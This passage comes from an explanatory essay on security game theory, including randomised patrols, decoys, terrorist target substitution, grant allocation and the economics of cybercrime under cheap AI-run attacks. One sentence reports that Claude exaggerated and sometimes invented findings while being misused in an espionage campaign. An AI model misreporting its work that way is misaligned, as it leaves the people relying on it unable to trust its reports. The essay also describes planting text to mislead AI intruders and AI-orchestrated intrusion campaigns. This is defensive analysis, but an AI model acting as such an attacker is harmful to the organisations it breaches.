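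Now suppose the second patrol wears plain clothes. The attacker sees one patrol every day and cannot tell whether there is another. On days with two patrols, the police can cover both valuable districts and leave the third open. The attacker still prefers the valuable districts, because each is unprotected on a quarter of all days and so offers 3, compared with 2 in the third district. The police lose nothing on days with two patrols and still lose 6 on the others, so their average loss falls from 3.75 to 3.

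Guo and colleagues prove that hiding patrols in this way never does worse than disclosing them if the game is zero-sum, but it can do worse in other games. Suppose catching an attacker in the third district were worth 8 to the police, so that they wanted to draw the attack there. On a day with two patrols, they would gain 0.5 on average by openly covering that district a quarter of the time, but nothing with a hidden patrol.

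### Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a Stackelberg security game since August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program, ARMOR, which also lets officers override its schedules. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police had previously kept a single checkpoint in place all day and moved it from road to road in a fixed sequence. Anyone who watched long enough could predict its location.

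Taylor and colleagues review several kinds of evidence about ARMOR. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule do better than six teams sent to terminals purely at random, and this advantage hardly depends on how the attacker breaks ties. But these calculations assume that the experts' payoffs are correct and that the attacker always makes its best choice.

Laboratory experiments relaxed that second assumption. Participants tried to steal gold from pirates in a game whose payoffs imitated an attack on an airport terminal. Some knew exactly how likely each target was to be guarded, while others had no information about this. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition, often by a large margin. However, students playing a game for money may not behave as terrorists would.

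The operational record is harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. There is no comparable month without ARMOR, and the airport had also used a larger security budget to add checkpoints. No one can count the attacks ARMOR deterred either, because that would require knowing what attackers would have done without it.

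The US Coast Guard uses a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in Boston. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes a version based on quantal response, a theory in which people choose better options more often but do not always choose the best. The Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success, but this is a user's judgement, not a measurement of risk. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012), officials said they had to spread limited resources over 361 ports and were testing the program in New York.

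### What spending gives away

The attacker in these games knows what each target is worth and how well protection works there. If only the defender knows these things, its spending can reveal them to the attacker.

An attacker who wants to destroy whatever the defender values most may look for the best-guarded building. Bier suggests that the defender might hide its protection, or mislead the attacker by guarding something worthless. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies similarly committed resources to places where they did not intend to land.

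Spending more to protect a site can also reveal that it is vulnerable. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, models this as a signalling game, in which one side can learn something it does not know from the other's actions. The extra protection reduces the loss from an attack but may make an attack more likely.

For example, suppose a stadium is worth 100 and an airport terminal 120, and the usual division of guards gives an attack on either a 50 per cent chance of success. The agency discovers a flaw that raises the chance at the stadium to 80 per cent. The attacker knows only that such a flaw has a 20 per cent probability, so it expects to gain 56 from the stadium and 60 from the terminal, and attacks the terminal. If the agency moves guards to the stadium, the attacker may infer that the flaw exists. Suppose each guard moved cuts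 the chance of success by 10 percentage points at the stadium and raises it by 5 at the terminal. If the attacker does infer the flaw, the lowest expected loss the agency can achieve by moving guards is 67.5, so it does better to leave them where they are and accept an expected loss of 60.

Powell finds that the defender generally allocates its resources in the same way regardless of how vulnerable a site is, provided that an extra dollar does no more good at a more vulnerable site. If a weakness is cheap to fix, the benefit of fixing it may outweigh the risk of revealing it.

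Zhuang and colleagues let the defender make statements as well. In each of two periods, it pays for either lasting defences or temporary patrols, then tells the truth about its choice, says nothing or lies. Truth costs nothing, silence costs 1 and a lie costs 2. In one example, the target is worth 20, and the attacker thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the defender is weak, with patrols that an attack would defeat one time in three. A strong defender's patrols would lose only one time in five. Both choose patrols, and the result depends on what an attack costs the attacker:

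| Cost of an attack | What the defender reveals | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both kinds of defender tell the truth | Always attacks |
| 4 | A strong defender stays silent in the first period | Attacks in the first period, then leaves the strong defender alone |
| 6 | A strong defender stays silent in the first period, and a weak one copies it a third of the time | Attacks a silent defender 85 per cent of the time in the first period |
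| 8 | Both kinds of defender tell the truth | Never attacks |

Silence matters only in the middle rows, where an attack is worthwhile against a weak defender but not a strong one. When an attack costs 4, a strong defender pays for silence to distinguish itself from a weak one. When an attack costs 6, a weak defender has a reason to stay silent too. If it does so a third of the time, a silent defender has a one-in-four chance of being strong, and the attacker's expected gain from attacking it equals the cost of the attack.

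These are numerical examples, not a general result, and such games often have several equilibria. Zhuang and colleagues keep the one with the highest combined payoff, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when the players are enemies. Silence might be a sign of weakness if the costs were different. They also cite an earlier finding by Zhuang and Bier that a defender should tell the truth if the attacker already knows everything about the defender except its choice of defences.

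### Decoys

A honeypot is a computer that looks valuable but exists only to attract intruders. It works because a thief looking for secret documents may not know which machine holds them. Suppose one real server is worth 10 to the thief, and the effort and risk of breaking into any machine are worthwhile only if the expected gain is more than 2. Four convincing decoys reduce the expected gain to 2, so the thief has no reason to try. An intruder who enters a decoy may also reveal their methods. Pawlick (2017) places such techniques in a longer history of military deception, which received particular attention during the Second World War and the Cold War.

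Decoys are usually cheap because they are flimsy, which an attacker can exploit. Levitin and Hausken (2011) show that an attacker who cannot tell real targets from false ones can often do better by attacking twice, first with minimal effort to destroy the decoys and then with greater effort against the targets that remain.

Suppose there are nine decoys and one real target with four units of hardening, and the attacker has ten units of effort. Under the lottery form, spreading the effort evenly gives a 20 per cent chance of destroying the real target. But if a tenth of a unit is enough to destroy a decoy, the attacker can remove all nine with less than a unit. It can then put nine units into the one left standing, which raises its chance of success to about 70 per cent.

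Recent research uses decoys against attackers that are AI systems. A language model that breaks into a computer has to read what it finds there, so a defender can plant text that leads it to worthless files, wastes its time or makes it reveal that it is a machine. Like other decoys, planted text works less well once the attacker expects it. A model's operator can train it to distrust such text, or have it test a file before acting on it.

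### How secrecy wears out

Hidden protection loses value as attackers find ways to see it. Bier cites a 2004 *Washington Times* report that a dress code had ruined the air marshals' secrecy. In the two-flight example, if the attacker always recognised the marshal, the defender would lose 6.67 on average with the random plan, but only 5 with a visible marshal on the first flight.

Suppose instead that the attacker discovers the draw with probability u. The defender's lowest expected loss is then

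3.33 × (1 + u), if u is no more than one half,

and 5 if u is higher. A 10 per cent chance of discovery raises the loss only to 3.67. Once the attacker finds out half the time, secrecy is worth nothing, and the defender should simply put the marshal on the first flight every day.

Long surveillance does less damage to a random schedule than to a permanent secret. An attacker who watches an airport for months can learn the probability of each schedule, which the police could have published anyway, but not which one they will use tomorrow. A hidden wall or camera stays where it is, so one discovery may expose it permanently.

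Lies similarly lose their effect with repeated use. In another of Zhuang and colleagues' examples, a defender that finds patrols expensive builds lasting defences and pretends to have patrols. If the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender did in the last one, the lie can work only once. If the attacker never learns this or the results of earlier attacks, the lie can work in both periods, but only within a narrow range of attack costs, which includes 9 but not 8 or 10.

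Secrecy is therefore most useful for protection that the defender can move easily but cannot spread everywhere, and against an attacker for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences. Suppose a burglar knows that one of a building's ten doors is unlocked, but not which one. If trying a locked door means arrest, the burglar gets in only 10 per cent of the time. If there is no penalty, a burglar who tries a different door each night gets in after five or six nights on average, and ten at most. If the owner picks the unlocked door at random each night, the average rises only to ten nights, and the burglar still has a 65 per cent chance of getting in within that time. If ten burglars each try a different door, one of them gets in on the first night even though none of them knew which door was unlocked.

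## Whether real attackers and governments behave as the models say

All the models assume that attackers look for weak points and respond when the defences change. Laboratory contests, played by students, only partly support this. Much of the evidence about real attackers comes from American airports, which began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973. Airports around the world soon did the same.

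### Metal detectors and embassy walls

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for the effects of this and five other policies in quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. They estimated how the counts of different kinds of attack moved together and whether each count shifted when a policy began, so they could see whether a fall in one kind of attack came with a rise in another.

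Sandler (2003) reports estimates in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that metal detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes and 7 more assassinations. Together, the three kinds of attack rose by about five a quarter. A 1990 study by Enders and others estimated a smaller fall in hijackings, of almost 11 a quarter from an average of more than 16. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) write in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s.

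Embassies show a similar pattern. Terrorists attacked American diplomatic targets about eight times a quarter before the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, and just over three times a quarter afterwards. But assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected grounds increased.

Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, found a slower shift of the same kind. They divided targets into officials, the military, businesses and private parties, and estimated when the usual number of attacks on each had changed. As governments protected officials and soldiers better, terrorists turned to businesses and private parties, and private parties became the preferred target. Brandt and Sandler also attribute the shift to terrorists wanting more carnage, some gaining state sponsors, and religious fundamentalists coming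 to dominate.

### What else changed in 1973

Hijackers faced several new risks at about the same time. The economist William Landes notes in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that convicted hijackers received average sentences of almost 30 years between 1972 and 1974, and that police caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976. No hijacker had died in an attempt before the third quarter of 1971, but 7 of the next 68 did. Landes forecast 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place, had there been no screening and had the chance of arrest stayed at its 1972 level. Because the forecast changes both conditions at once, we can't tell from it how much of the difference came from the metal detectors.

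In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analysed the time between successive hijacking attempts, using 828 attempts from before 1986. They treated three measures against hijacking from January and February 1973 as one because the dates were too close together to separate their effects. After these measures, the rate of new attempts was about 61 per cent lower worldwide and 80 per cent lower for flights from American airports, other things being equal.

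Dugan and colleagues also separated terrorists, who made political, economic, religious or social demands, from other hijackers. The rate fell by about 63 per cent for other hijackers and by 47 per cent for terrorists, but the estimate for terrorists is based on only 123 attempts and is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies did not deter terrorists. It is safer to say that we cannot tell from these data, since the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

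Their data also raise a problem for the substitution estimates. Only about 15 per cent of the hijackers in their sample were terrorists, and a third of the attempts involved flights to Cuba. Someone who only wanted to get to Cuba had no reason to kidnap a diplomat when he could no longer get a gun onto a plane. So the people responsible for the extra kidnappings and assassinations after 1973 may not have been the people the metal detectors stopped. The embassy evidence is easier to interpret, because the attackers seem to have wanted the same victims before and after embassies were fortified.

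A systematic review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism, according to a summary by Public Safety Canada. The summary says that metal detectors reduced hijackings but may have displaced attacks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport screening as "Promising" for preventing hijackings, but the rating does not cover terrorism as a whole.

There is less evidence that threats of punishment deter terrorists. Sandler reports that American laws passed in 1984, including one that allowed life imprisonment for taking American hostages, had no detectable effect. Most attacks on Americans happened abroad, where the attackers had little reason to fear an American court. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months and took about a year to return to their previous level. Retaliation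 may therefore be a poor way to raise K, the attacker's opportunity cost, at least in the short run.

### Attackers who return to the same targets

Some groups keep attacking the same kinds of target. The Counter Extremism Project lists the regular targets of al-Qaeda and ISIS as aviation, the police and military, public spaces and transport, Jewish and Christian institutions, and cartoonists who have drawn Muhammad. Several of these are heavily guarded, which may make attacking them more prestigious.

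Attackers can respond to defences by changing their methods while keeping the same targets, as they have in aviation. After metal detectors arrived, hijackers turned to plastic guns and to bottles of liquid that they said were inflammable. RANE's *The Struggle to Harden Soft Targets* (2016) describes a man who carried a bomb onto a Philippine Airlines flight in separate parts in December 1994, assembled it in the lavatory and got off at a stop on the way. The explosion killed one passenger. It was a rehearsal for an attack on several airliners organised by Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who later planned the September 11 attacks. Sandler describes hijackers who had already planned to crash a plane into a city in 1986 and 1994, before commandos stopped them on the ground.

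A group that keeps attacking airliners after their security improves may still be responding to defences. If it values an airliner highly enough, it will look for a way around the new barrier before it looks for another target. Hardening then lowers the probability of success only until the group finds a method that works. Most of the models can't represent this, because their attacker chooses once and faces a fixed relation between spending and success.

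The models are hard to refute because any choice of target looks rational if one assumes that the attacker values that target enough. A proper test would need an estimate of the attacker's values made before the attack, and that estimate might become outdated. Clauset (2010) used data on attacks, countermeasures and public opinion in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and found that the strategic behaviour of Palestinian groups changed over time.

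### The cost of misjudging the attacker

A defender who cannot tell whether an attacker responds to defences can allow for both possibilities. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, assume that the attacker is strategic with probability s. A strategic attacker takes the best available strike. A non-strategic one hits target *i* with a fixed probability hᵢ, whatever the defences. If vᵢ is the target's value to both sides, the expected loss from one attack is

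s × max(pᵢvᵢ) + (1 − s) × (h₁p₁v₁ + h₂p₂v₂ + … + hₙpₙvₙ).

Shan and Zhuang applied this to 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million, using each area's expected property loss from terrorism as its value. In one of their cases, each $1 million spent in an area cuts the success probability there by about 1 per cent, and a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit New York or Chicago. The defender can plan for either kind of attacker:

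| Defender's plan | Expected loss, strategic attacker ($m) | Expected loss, non-strategic attacker ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling, which protects six cities | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Protecting only New York and Chicago | 57.0 | 7.5 |

Wrongly assuming that the attacker is strategic costs about $13 million. The opposite mistake costs $36 million, because a strategic attacker would attack San Francisco, which that plan leaves unprotected. Levelling is therefore the better plan unless the attacker is more than 73 per cent likely to be non-strategic. Knowing the exact probability helps little. If the probability is 50 per cent, the best possible plan still has an expected loss of about $20.4 million.

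That break-even figure was the lowest in the 12 main cases. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the figure stayed above 58 per cent, though they acknowledge that it can fall below half in extreme cases. They conclude that game-theoretic planning is fairly safe even against attackers who may not be strategic. But they assume that the defender knows which cities a non-strategic attacker prefers and agrees with a strategic attacker on what each city is worth, so the result is little evidence of how well such planning works when the defender is wrong about those values.

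### Where the grants went

American spending after 2001 looked very different from levelling. Every state received a minimum share of 0.75 per cent, which gave places like Wyoming more per person than New York. The Urban Area Security Initiative was supposed to correct this by funding high-risk cities, but it soon grew from seven cities to 80, and the additions included several with fewer than half a million people.

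Bier cites a congressional committee's finding that almost a third of states distributed federal money by formulas that left out need and every risk factor except population. California gave each county a base amount of $5,000. An official in a rural Washington State county said, "We're getting stuff we won't use", and thought the equipment should have gone to Seattle.

Shan and Zhuang list the Urban Area Security Initiative grants for 2004. The table compares some of them with the amounts levelling would allocate from the same $675 million, under three assumptions about how much $1 million lowers an attack's chance of success.

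| Urban area | Expected property loss ($m) | Actual grant ($m) | Levelling, 1% reduction ($m) | Levelling, 5% reduction ($m) | Levelling, 63% reduction ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 413 | 47.0 | 298.7 | 107.4 | 19.5 |
| Chicago | 115 | 34.1 | 170.9 | 81.8 | 18.2 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 26.5 | 100.7 | 67.8 | 17.5 |
| Philadelphia | 21 | 23.1 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 16.5 |
| Houston | 11 | 20.0 | 0 | 34.9 | 15.9 |
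| Orange County | 3.7 | 25.4 | 0 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Fresno | 0.2 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 11.8 |

New York accounted for 52 per cent of the expected losses in the 47 areas but received 7 per cent of the grant money. Under the first assumption, a strategic attacker could expect to gain $258 million from attacking New York with the actual grants in place, compared with $20.8 million under levelling.

Under the last assumption, however, New York should have received less than it did and Fresno more. If security money is that effective, a little is enough almost anywhere, so it makes sense to spread it widely. But this assumption is not believable, because levelling would then cut the expected loss from an attack to less than $2. The case against the grants depends on security money being much less effective, which seems likely, though nobody has measured it.

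One criticism holds under all three assumptions. If a dollar is equally effective everywhere, levelling never gives a less valuable area more money than a more valuable one, yet Orange County received more than Philadelphia or Houston, which both rank above it in expected property losses. That ranking is open to question, because the loss figures already include a guess about where terrorists will strike, and a ranking by expected deaths might differ.

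Later assessments were nearly as critical. The Department of Homeland Security adopted a risk-based method for its grants in 2006, but Shan and Zhuang, citing a 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, say the method's measures of risk were still limited. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, cite an estimate by Sandler, Arce and Enders that the rapid increase in counterterrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 produced only five to eight cents of benefit per dollar, though that figure covers far more than grants to states and cities.

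### Pork and hedging

Critics of the grants called them pork-barrel spending, meaning that money went to low-risk places for political reasons. The economist Benjamin Zycher partly defended them as "efficient" pork, arguing that if small states will not vote for a security programme that gives them nothing, protecting New York may require giving them money too. Bier cites Brunet's reply that the 0.75 per cent minimum was larger than the minimum in most federal grant programmes. Congress had evidently passed those other programmes with smaller minimums.

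Spreading money can also be a hedge against irrational terrorists, who Shan and Zhuang acknowledge might attack low-risk places. This is a reason to give unlikely targets something, but it hardly justifies giving every state the same minimum regardless of what it has to lose. Bier adds that protecting minor targets may lead terrorists towards attacks that are harder to carry out but kill more people.

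### Game theory or risk analysis?

The grants were part of a wider dispute about method. Users of probabilistic risk analysis, the method that Brown and Cox criticised, object that game theorists assume terrorists know more and can compute more than they really can. They also complain that following game-theoretic advice would mean protecting a few top targets and neglecting the rest. Game theorists answer that fixing the probability of attack in advance ignores how defending one target can shift attacks to others.

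Game theorists and risk analysts both have reasonable replies. Game theorists can point to Shan and Zhuang's results, which suggest that overestimating an attacker usually does less harm than underestimating one, and to Bier's models, in which uncertainty about the attacker's values leads the defender to hedge. Risk analysts can say that their method does not require a fixed probability of attack, because they can ask experts to estimate it again for each plan the government is considering.

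Once they do, the two methods are similar, since Bier's defender also revises the probability of each attack as the defences change. Researchers still disagree about whether to derive the change from assumptions about the attacker's aims or to ask experts for it directly. Shan and Zhuang describe the methods as complementary, and concede that game-theoretic models can be hard to put into practice and may not scale to problems of realistic size.

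Both methods need numbers that governments do not have. Experts' rankings can roughly indicate an attacker's values, as in Wang and Bier's study of ten cities. But rankings don't show how much a dollar of hardening lowers the chance of a successful attack, and whether levelling protects six cities or all 47 depends on that number. Terrorist attacks are too rare to estimate it from. Staged break-ins at real sites could give rough estimates, though a hired intruder may not try what a terrorist would.

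## Why most targets escaped attack, and what AI changes

Attacks on computers are far more common than terrorist attacks, and they pose a puzzle for weakest-link models. A guessable password or an outdated program can let an intruder in. Many internet users have such a weakness, yet most of them get through the year unharmed.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, traces the puzzle to the usual picture of computer security, in which one determined attacker tries every available method against one user. That user does have to block every method. But there were about two billion internet users when Herley wrote. Even with two million criminals, there would have been 1,000 users for each one, so most users could not have had a determined attacker of their own.

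### Attacks that have to pay

A criminal who wants money also has to make a profit. If G is the gain from an attack and C is its cost, attacking is worthwhile only if

E(G) − C > 0,

where E(G) is the average gain over all attacks, including the failures. The cost covers finding a suitable victim and turning access into money as well as breaking in. It works like the opportunity cost K in the earlier models. A target that offers less than C is safe from such a criminal, however weak its defences.

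Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a self-spreading virus, doubling that number adds very little to the cost. A non-scalable attack needs work for each person, as when a con artist researches people before writing to them, so doubling the number about doubles the cost.

Scalable attacks reach nearly everyone, so everyone needs some defence against them. But few attack methods are scalable, and an attack on millions of people is hard to hide. Non-scalable attacks can be much more likely to succeed against any one person, but they are worthwhile for criminals only where the expected gain is high. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that most users never experience most attacks.

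### One profitable victim in 100,000

Criminals also have to tell profitable victims from unprofitable ones, which gets harder as the profitable ones become rarer. Suppose 1 person in 100 would be profitable to attack, or 10,000 in a population of a million. All 10,000 have some visible sign, such as an occupation or address, but so do 1,111 other people. Somebody with the sign then has a 90 per cent chance of being profitable to attack.

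If only 1 person in 100,000 were profitable, the same sign would pick out ten profitable victims and about 1,120 others, so the chance that someone it picked out was profitable would be 0.88 per cent. Herley gives 0.09 per cent, using a shortcut that is accurate only when both chances are small. Even with the correct figure, the sign would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time, although it was almost always right in the first case.

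If a fraction d of people are profitable to attack and a fraction T of attacks must pay off, the sign has to be about T/d times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. When 1 person in 10,000 is profitable, a criminal who needs one success in 20 attacks needs a sign that is 500 times as common. For comparison, Herley's figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is only about 14.5 times as likely in a woman with breast cancer as in one without it.

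The fraction T is the cost of an attack divided by the gain from a profitable victim, so when attacks are cheaper, criminals can use less reliable signs of who is profitable. The table assumes that a profitable victim yields $2,000 and that 1 person in 10,000 is profitable.

| Cost of one attack ($) | Share of attacks that must pay off (%) | How many times as common the sign must be among profitable victims |
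|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 |

At 20 cents, the criminal can break even by attacking everyone and no longer needs a sign at all.

### How careful users protect careless ones

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that an attacker who targets a whole population faces the sum of its members' defensive efforts rather than its weakest link. In the paper's example, knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

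Suppose an attacker must spend $5 to find out the name of a customer's dog, and gains $100 if that name is the customer's password. The attack is profitable only if more than 5 per cent of customers use such passwords. If some customers become more careful and the share falls from 6 to 4 per cent, the attack stops. The 4 per cent who still use their dog's name then escape attack, although their passwords are no stronger than before.

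This protection depends on the cost of each attempt. If AI could find a customer's dog's name for 5 cents, the attack would be profitable as long as more than 1 customer in 2,000 used their dog's name as a password. Herley accepts that if attacks cost nothing, the usual view would be right and users would have to block every possible attack.

### Firms that were not worth attacking

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, calls the old situation "attacker scarcity". Its *Offense at Scale* explains that a software firm with 50 employees faced little risk of an expert intrusion, even without good defences, because the few people capable of one had more valuable targets.

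Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe many organisations that run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. In the next edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), the figures rose to 34 and 47 per cent.

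The same survey suggests that these firms did not do more because attacks rarely did much harm. Although 43 per cent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, most of these involved phishing (fraudulent messages), and only 3 per cent of businesses had been victims of cyber crime other than phishing. The typical business said its most disruptive incident had cost nothing. Businesses may have missed some attacks, and the interviews ended in December 2025, before some of the largest improvements in AI models' hacking abilities.

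Being small never protected a firm from scalable attacks. According to Computer Weekly, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that many small firms wrongly think they are too small for criminals to notice. Large firms can be careless too. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax left one old system without a security update for months, and intruders took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit had warned the company about its updating process years earlier, so weak defences are not always a calculated choice.

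Murphy and Stone identify three things that used to limit the number of attacks. People had to carry out many of the steps, few people had the training, and some of those who did feared arrest. They expect AI to weaken all three limits, because it can run an attack, coach a beginner and remove the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify a culprit.

With AI, tailoring an attack to each victim may now take a few dollars of computing instead of hours of an expert's time. Tailored attacks are still not scalable in Herley's strict sense, because attacking twice as many victims takes about twice as much computing.

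### What an AI-run attack costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured some of these costs on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download and run.

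The cheap attempts did not get far, however. GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps. In other tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the later GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. All these attempts began inside a network that nobody was defending.

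Separate exercises cost even less to solve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, at $1.16 per solved task. Unlike these puzzles, which all have a solution, a real system may have no weakness within the attacker's reach.

Difficult targets still take a lot of computing to attack. AISI finds that each doubling of the computing budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much computing as the last. An attacker with a limited budget may therefore do better by trying many easy targets than by persisting with a hard one.

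Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a real campaign against more than 1,200 websites, in which some successful intrusions cost roughly $50. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, attributes what appears to be the same campaign to a single criminal. If each website belonged to a different company, about 8 per cent of the attacks succeeded. If every attempt cost $50, including the failures, each breach cost about $600 on average. The true average could be higher or lower, since the $50 figure covers only some of the successes.

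As attacks get cheaper, targets need better defences to deter them. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives that an attack stops being profitable once the chance of blocking it exceeds 1 − C/G, where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain from a success. If a success brings in $10,000 and an attempt costs $1,000, a target that blocks more than 90 per cent of attempts is not worth attacking. If an attempt costs $50, the target has to block more than 99.5 per cent. If attempts succeed with probability e^(−x) against a target with x units of hardening, the hardening required rises from 2.3 units to 5.3.

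### One operator, many targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

In one part of the operation, the AI worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. At that rate, one person could supervise about 25 parallel copies, each attacking a different target. If Herley's two million attackers could each manage 20 tailored attacks a year, they would reach at most 2 per cent of two billion users. Running 25 copies each would raise that limit to half.

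That is an upper estimate, because supervision took more time at other stages. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the group had to check its results. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters".

Other attackers soon ran campaigns of similar size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one against more than 20 organisations, apparently run by Russian spies, and another, whose operators included two undergraduates, against about 50. In a third, a criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. People still chose the targets. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it sees only attacks that use its own models, so these cases don't show how common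 such campaigns are.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI's work rather than for their technical skill. The number of trained hackers may therefore no longer limit the number of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that if attacks become fully autonomous, their number may depend on AI's capabilities rather than on how many people want to attack.

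Published reports of AI-assisted attacks have risen quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. Some of the increase may be due to greater attention from journalists and security firms.

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that of the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland confirmed, four succeeded. This is not a reliable success rate, because failed attacks are easier to miss.

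AI attackers also tend to be easy to notice. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's finding that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the NCSC made a similar observation in March. This helps a defender who is watching, but many of the firms Murphy and Stone describe are not watching. Noticing an attack also does not reveal who is behind it.

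### Why access is not the same as money

Even if breaking in became almost free, criminals would still have to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not the supply of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Criminals could buy stolen bank logins for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, and control of 1,000 infected computers for $100 to $180.

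*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews studies that found the same pattern elsewhere. For example, most payments for products advertised by spam passed through a few banks, which were much harder to replace than websites. If cashing out is the bottleneck, cheaper break-ins may mainly lower the price of stolen access.

Criminals' own accounts partly support this. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that cybercrime communities had barely discussed using AI to expand most existing kinds of crime. Where criminals had adopted AI, competition was reducing the profit from each victim, and some romance scammers complained of losing victims to chatbots. The study appeared in March 2026, before that year's larger campaigns, and skilled criminals may not discuss their methods where researchers can read them.

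AI may also make cashing out easier. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models let criminals tailor an attack to each victim instead of relying on whatever works against most people. They said some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected falling prices to change that. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cheap attempts can be profitable even if very few succeed.

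Some attacks lead to money more directly. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a warning from India's cybersecurity agency about attackers who misuse companies' ordinary procedures to trigger payments. Anthropic's 2026 report describes attackers who steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI services. They can sell the keys or use them to run further attacks at the victim's expense and in its name.

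### Attackers who do not want money

Herley's argument applies to far fewer targets when the attacker wants something other than money. Somebody who wants to embarrass a celebrity or deface a website succeeds as soon as they get in. They don't need money mules, and they can attack victims who are easy to breach but worth nothing to a thief.

Suppose an attacker could break into 1 organisation in 100, but only 1 in 100 of those would yield a profit. Then only 1 organisation in 10,000 is a suitable target for a thief, compared with 1 in 100 for a vandal, who doesn't need a profit. If each needs one success in 20 attacks, the thief must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among suitable targets as among other organisations, while the vandal needs one only about five times as common.

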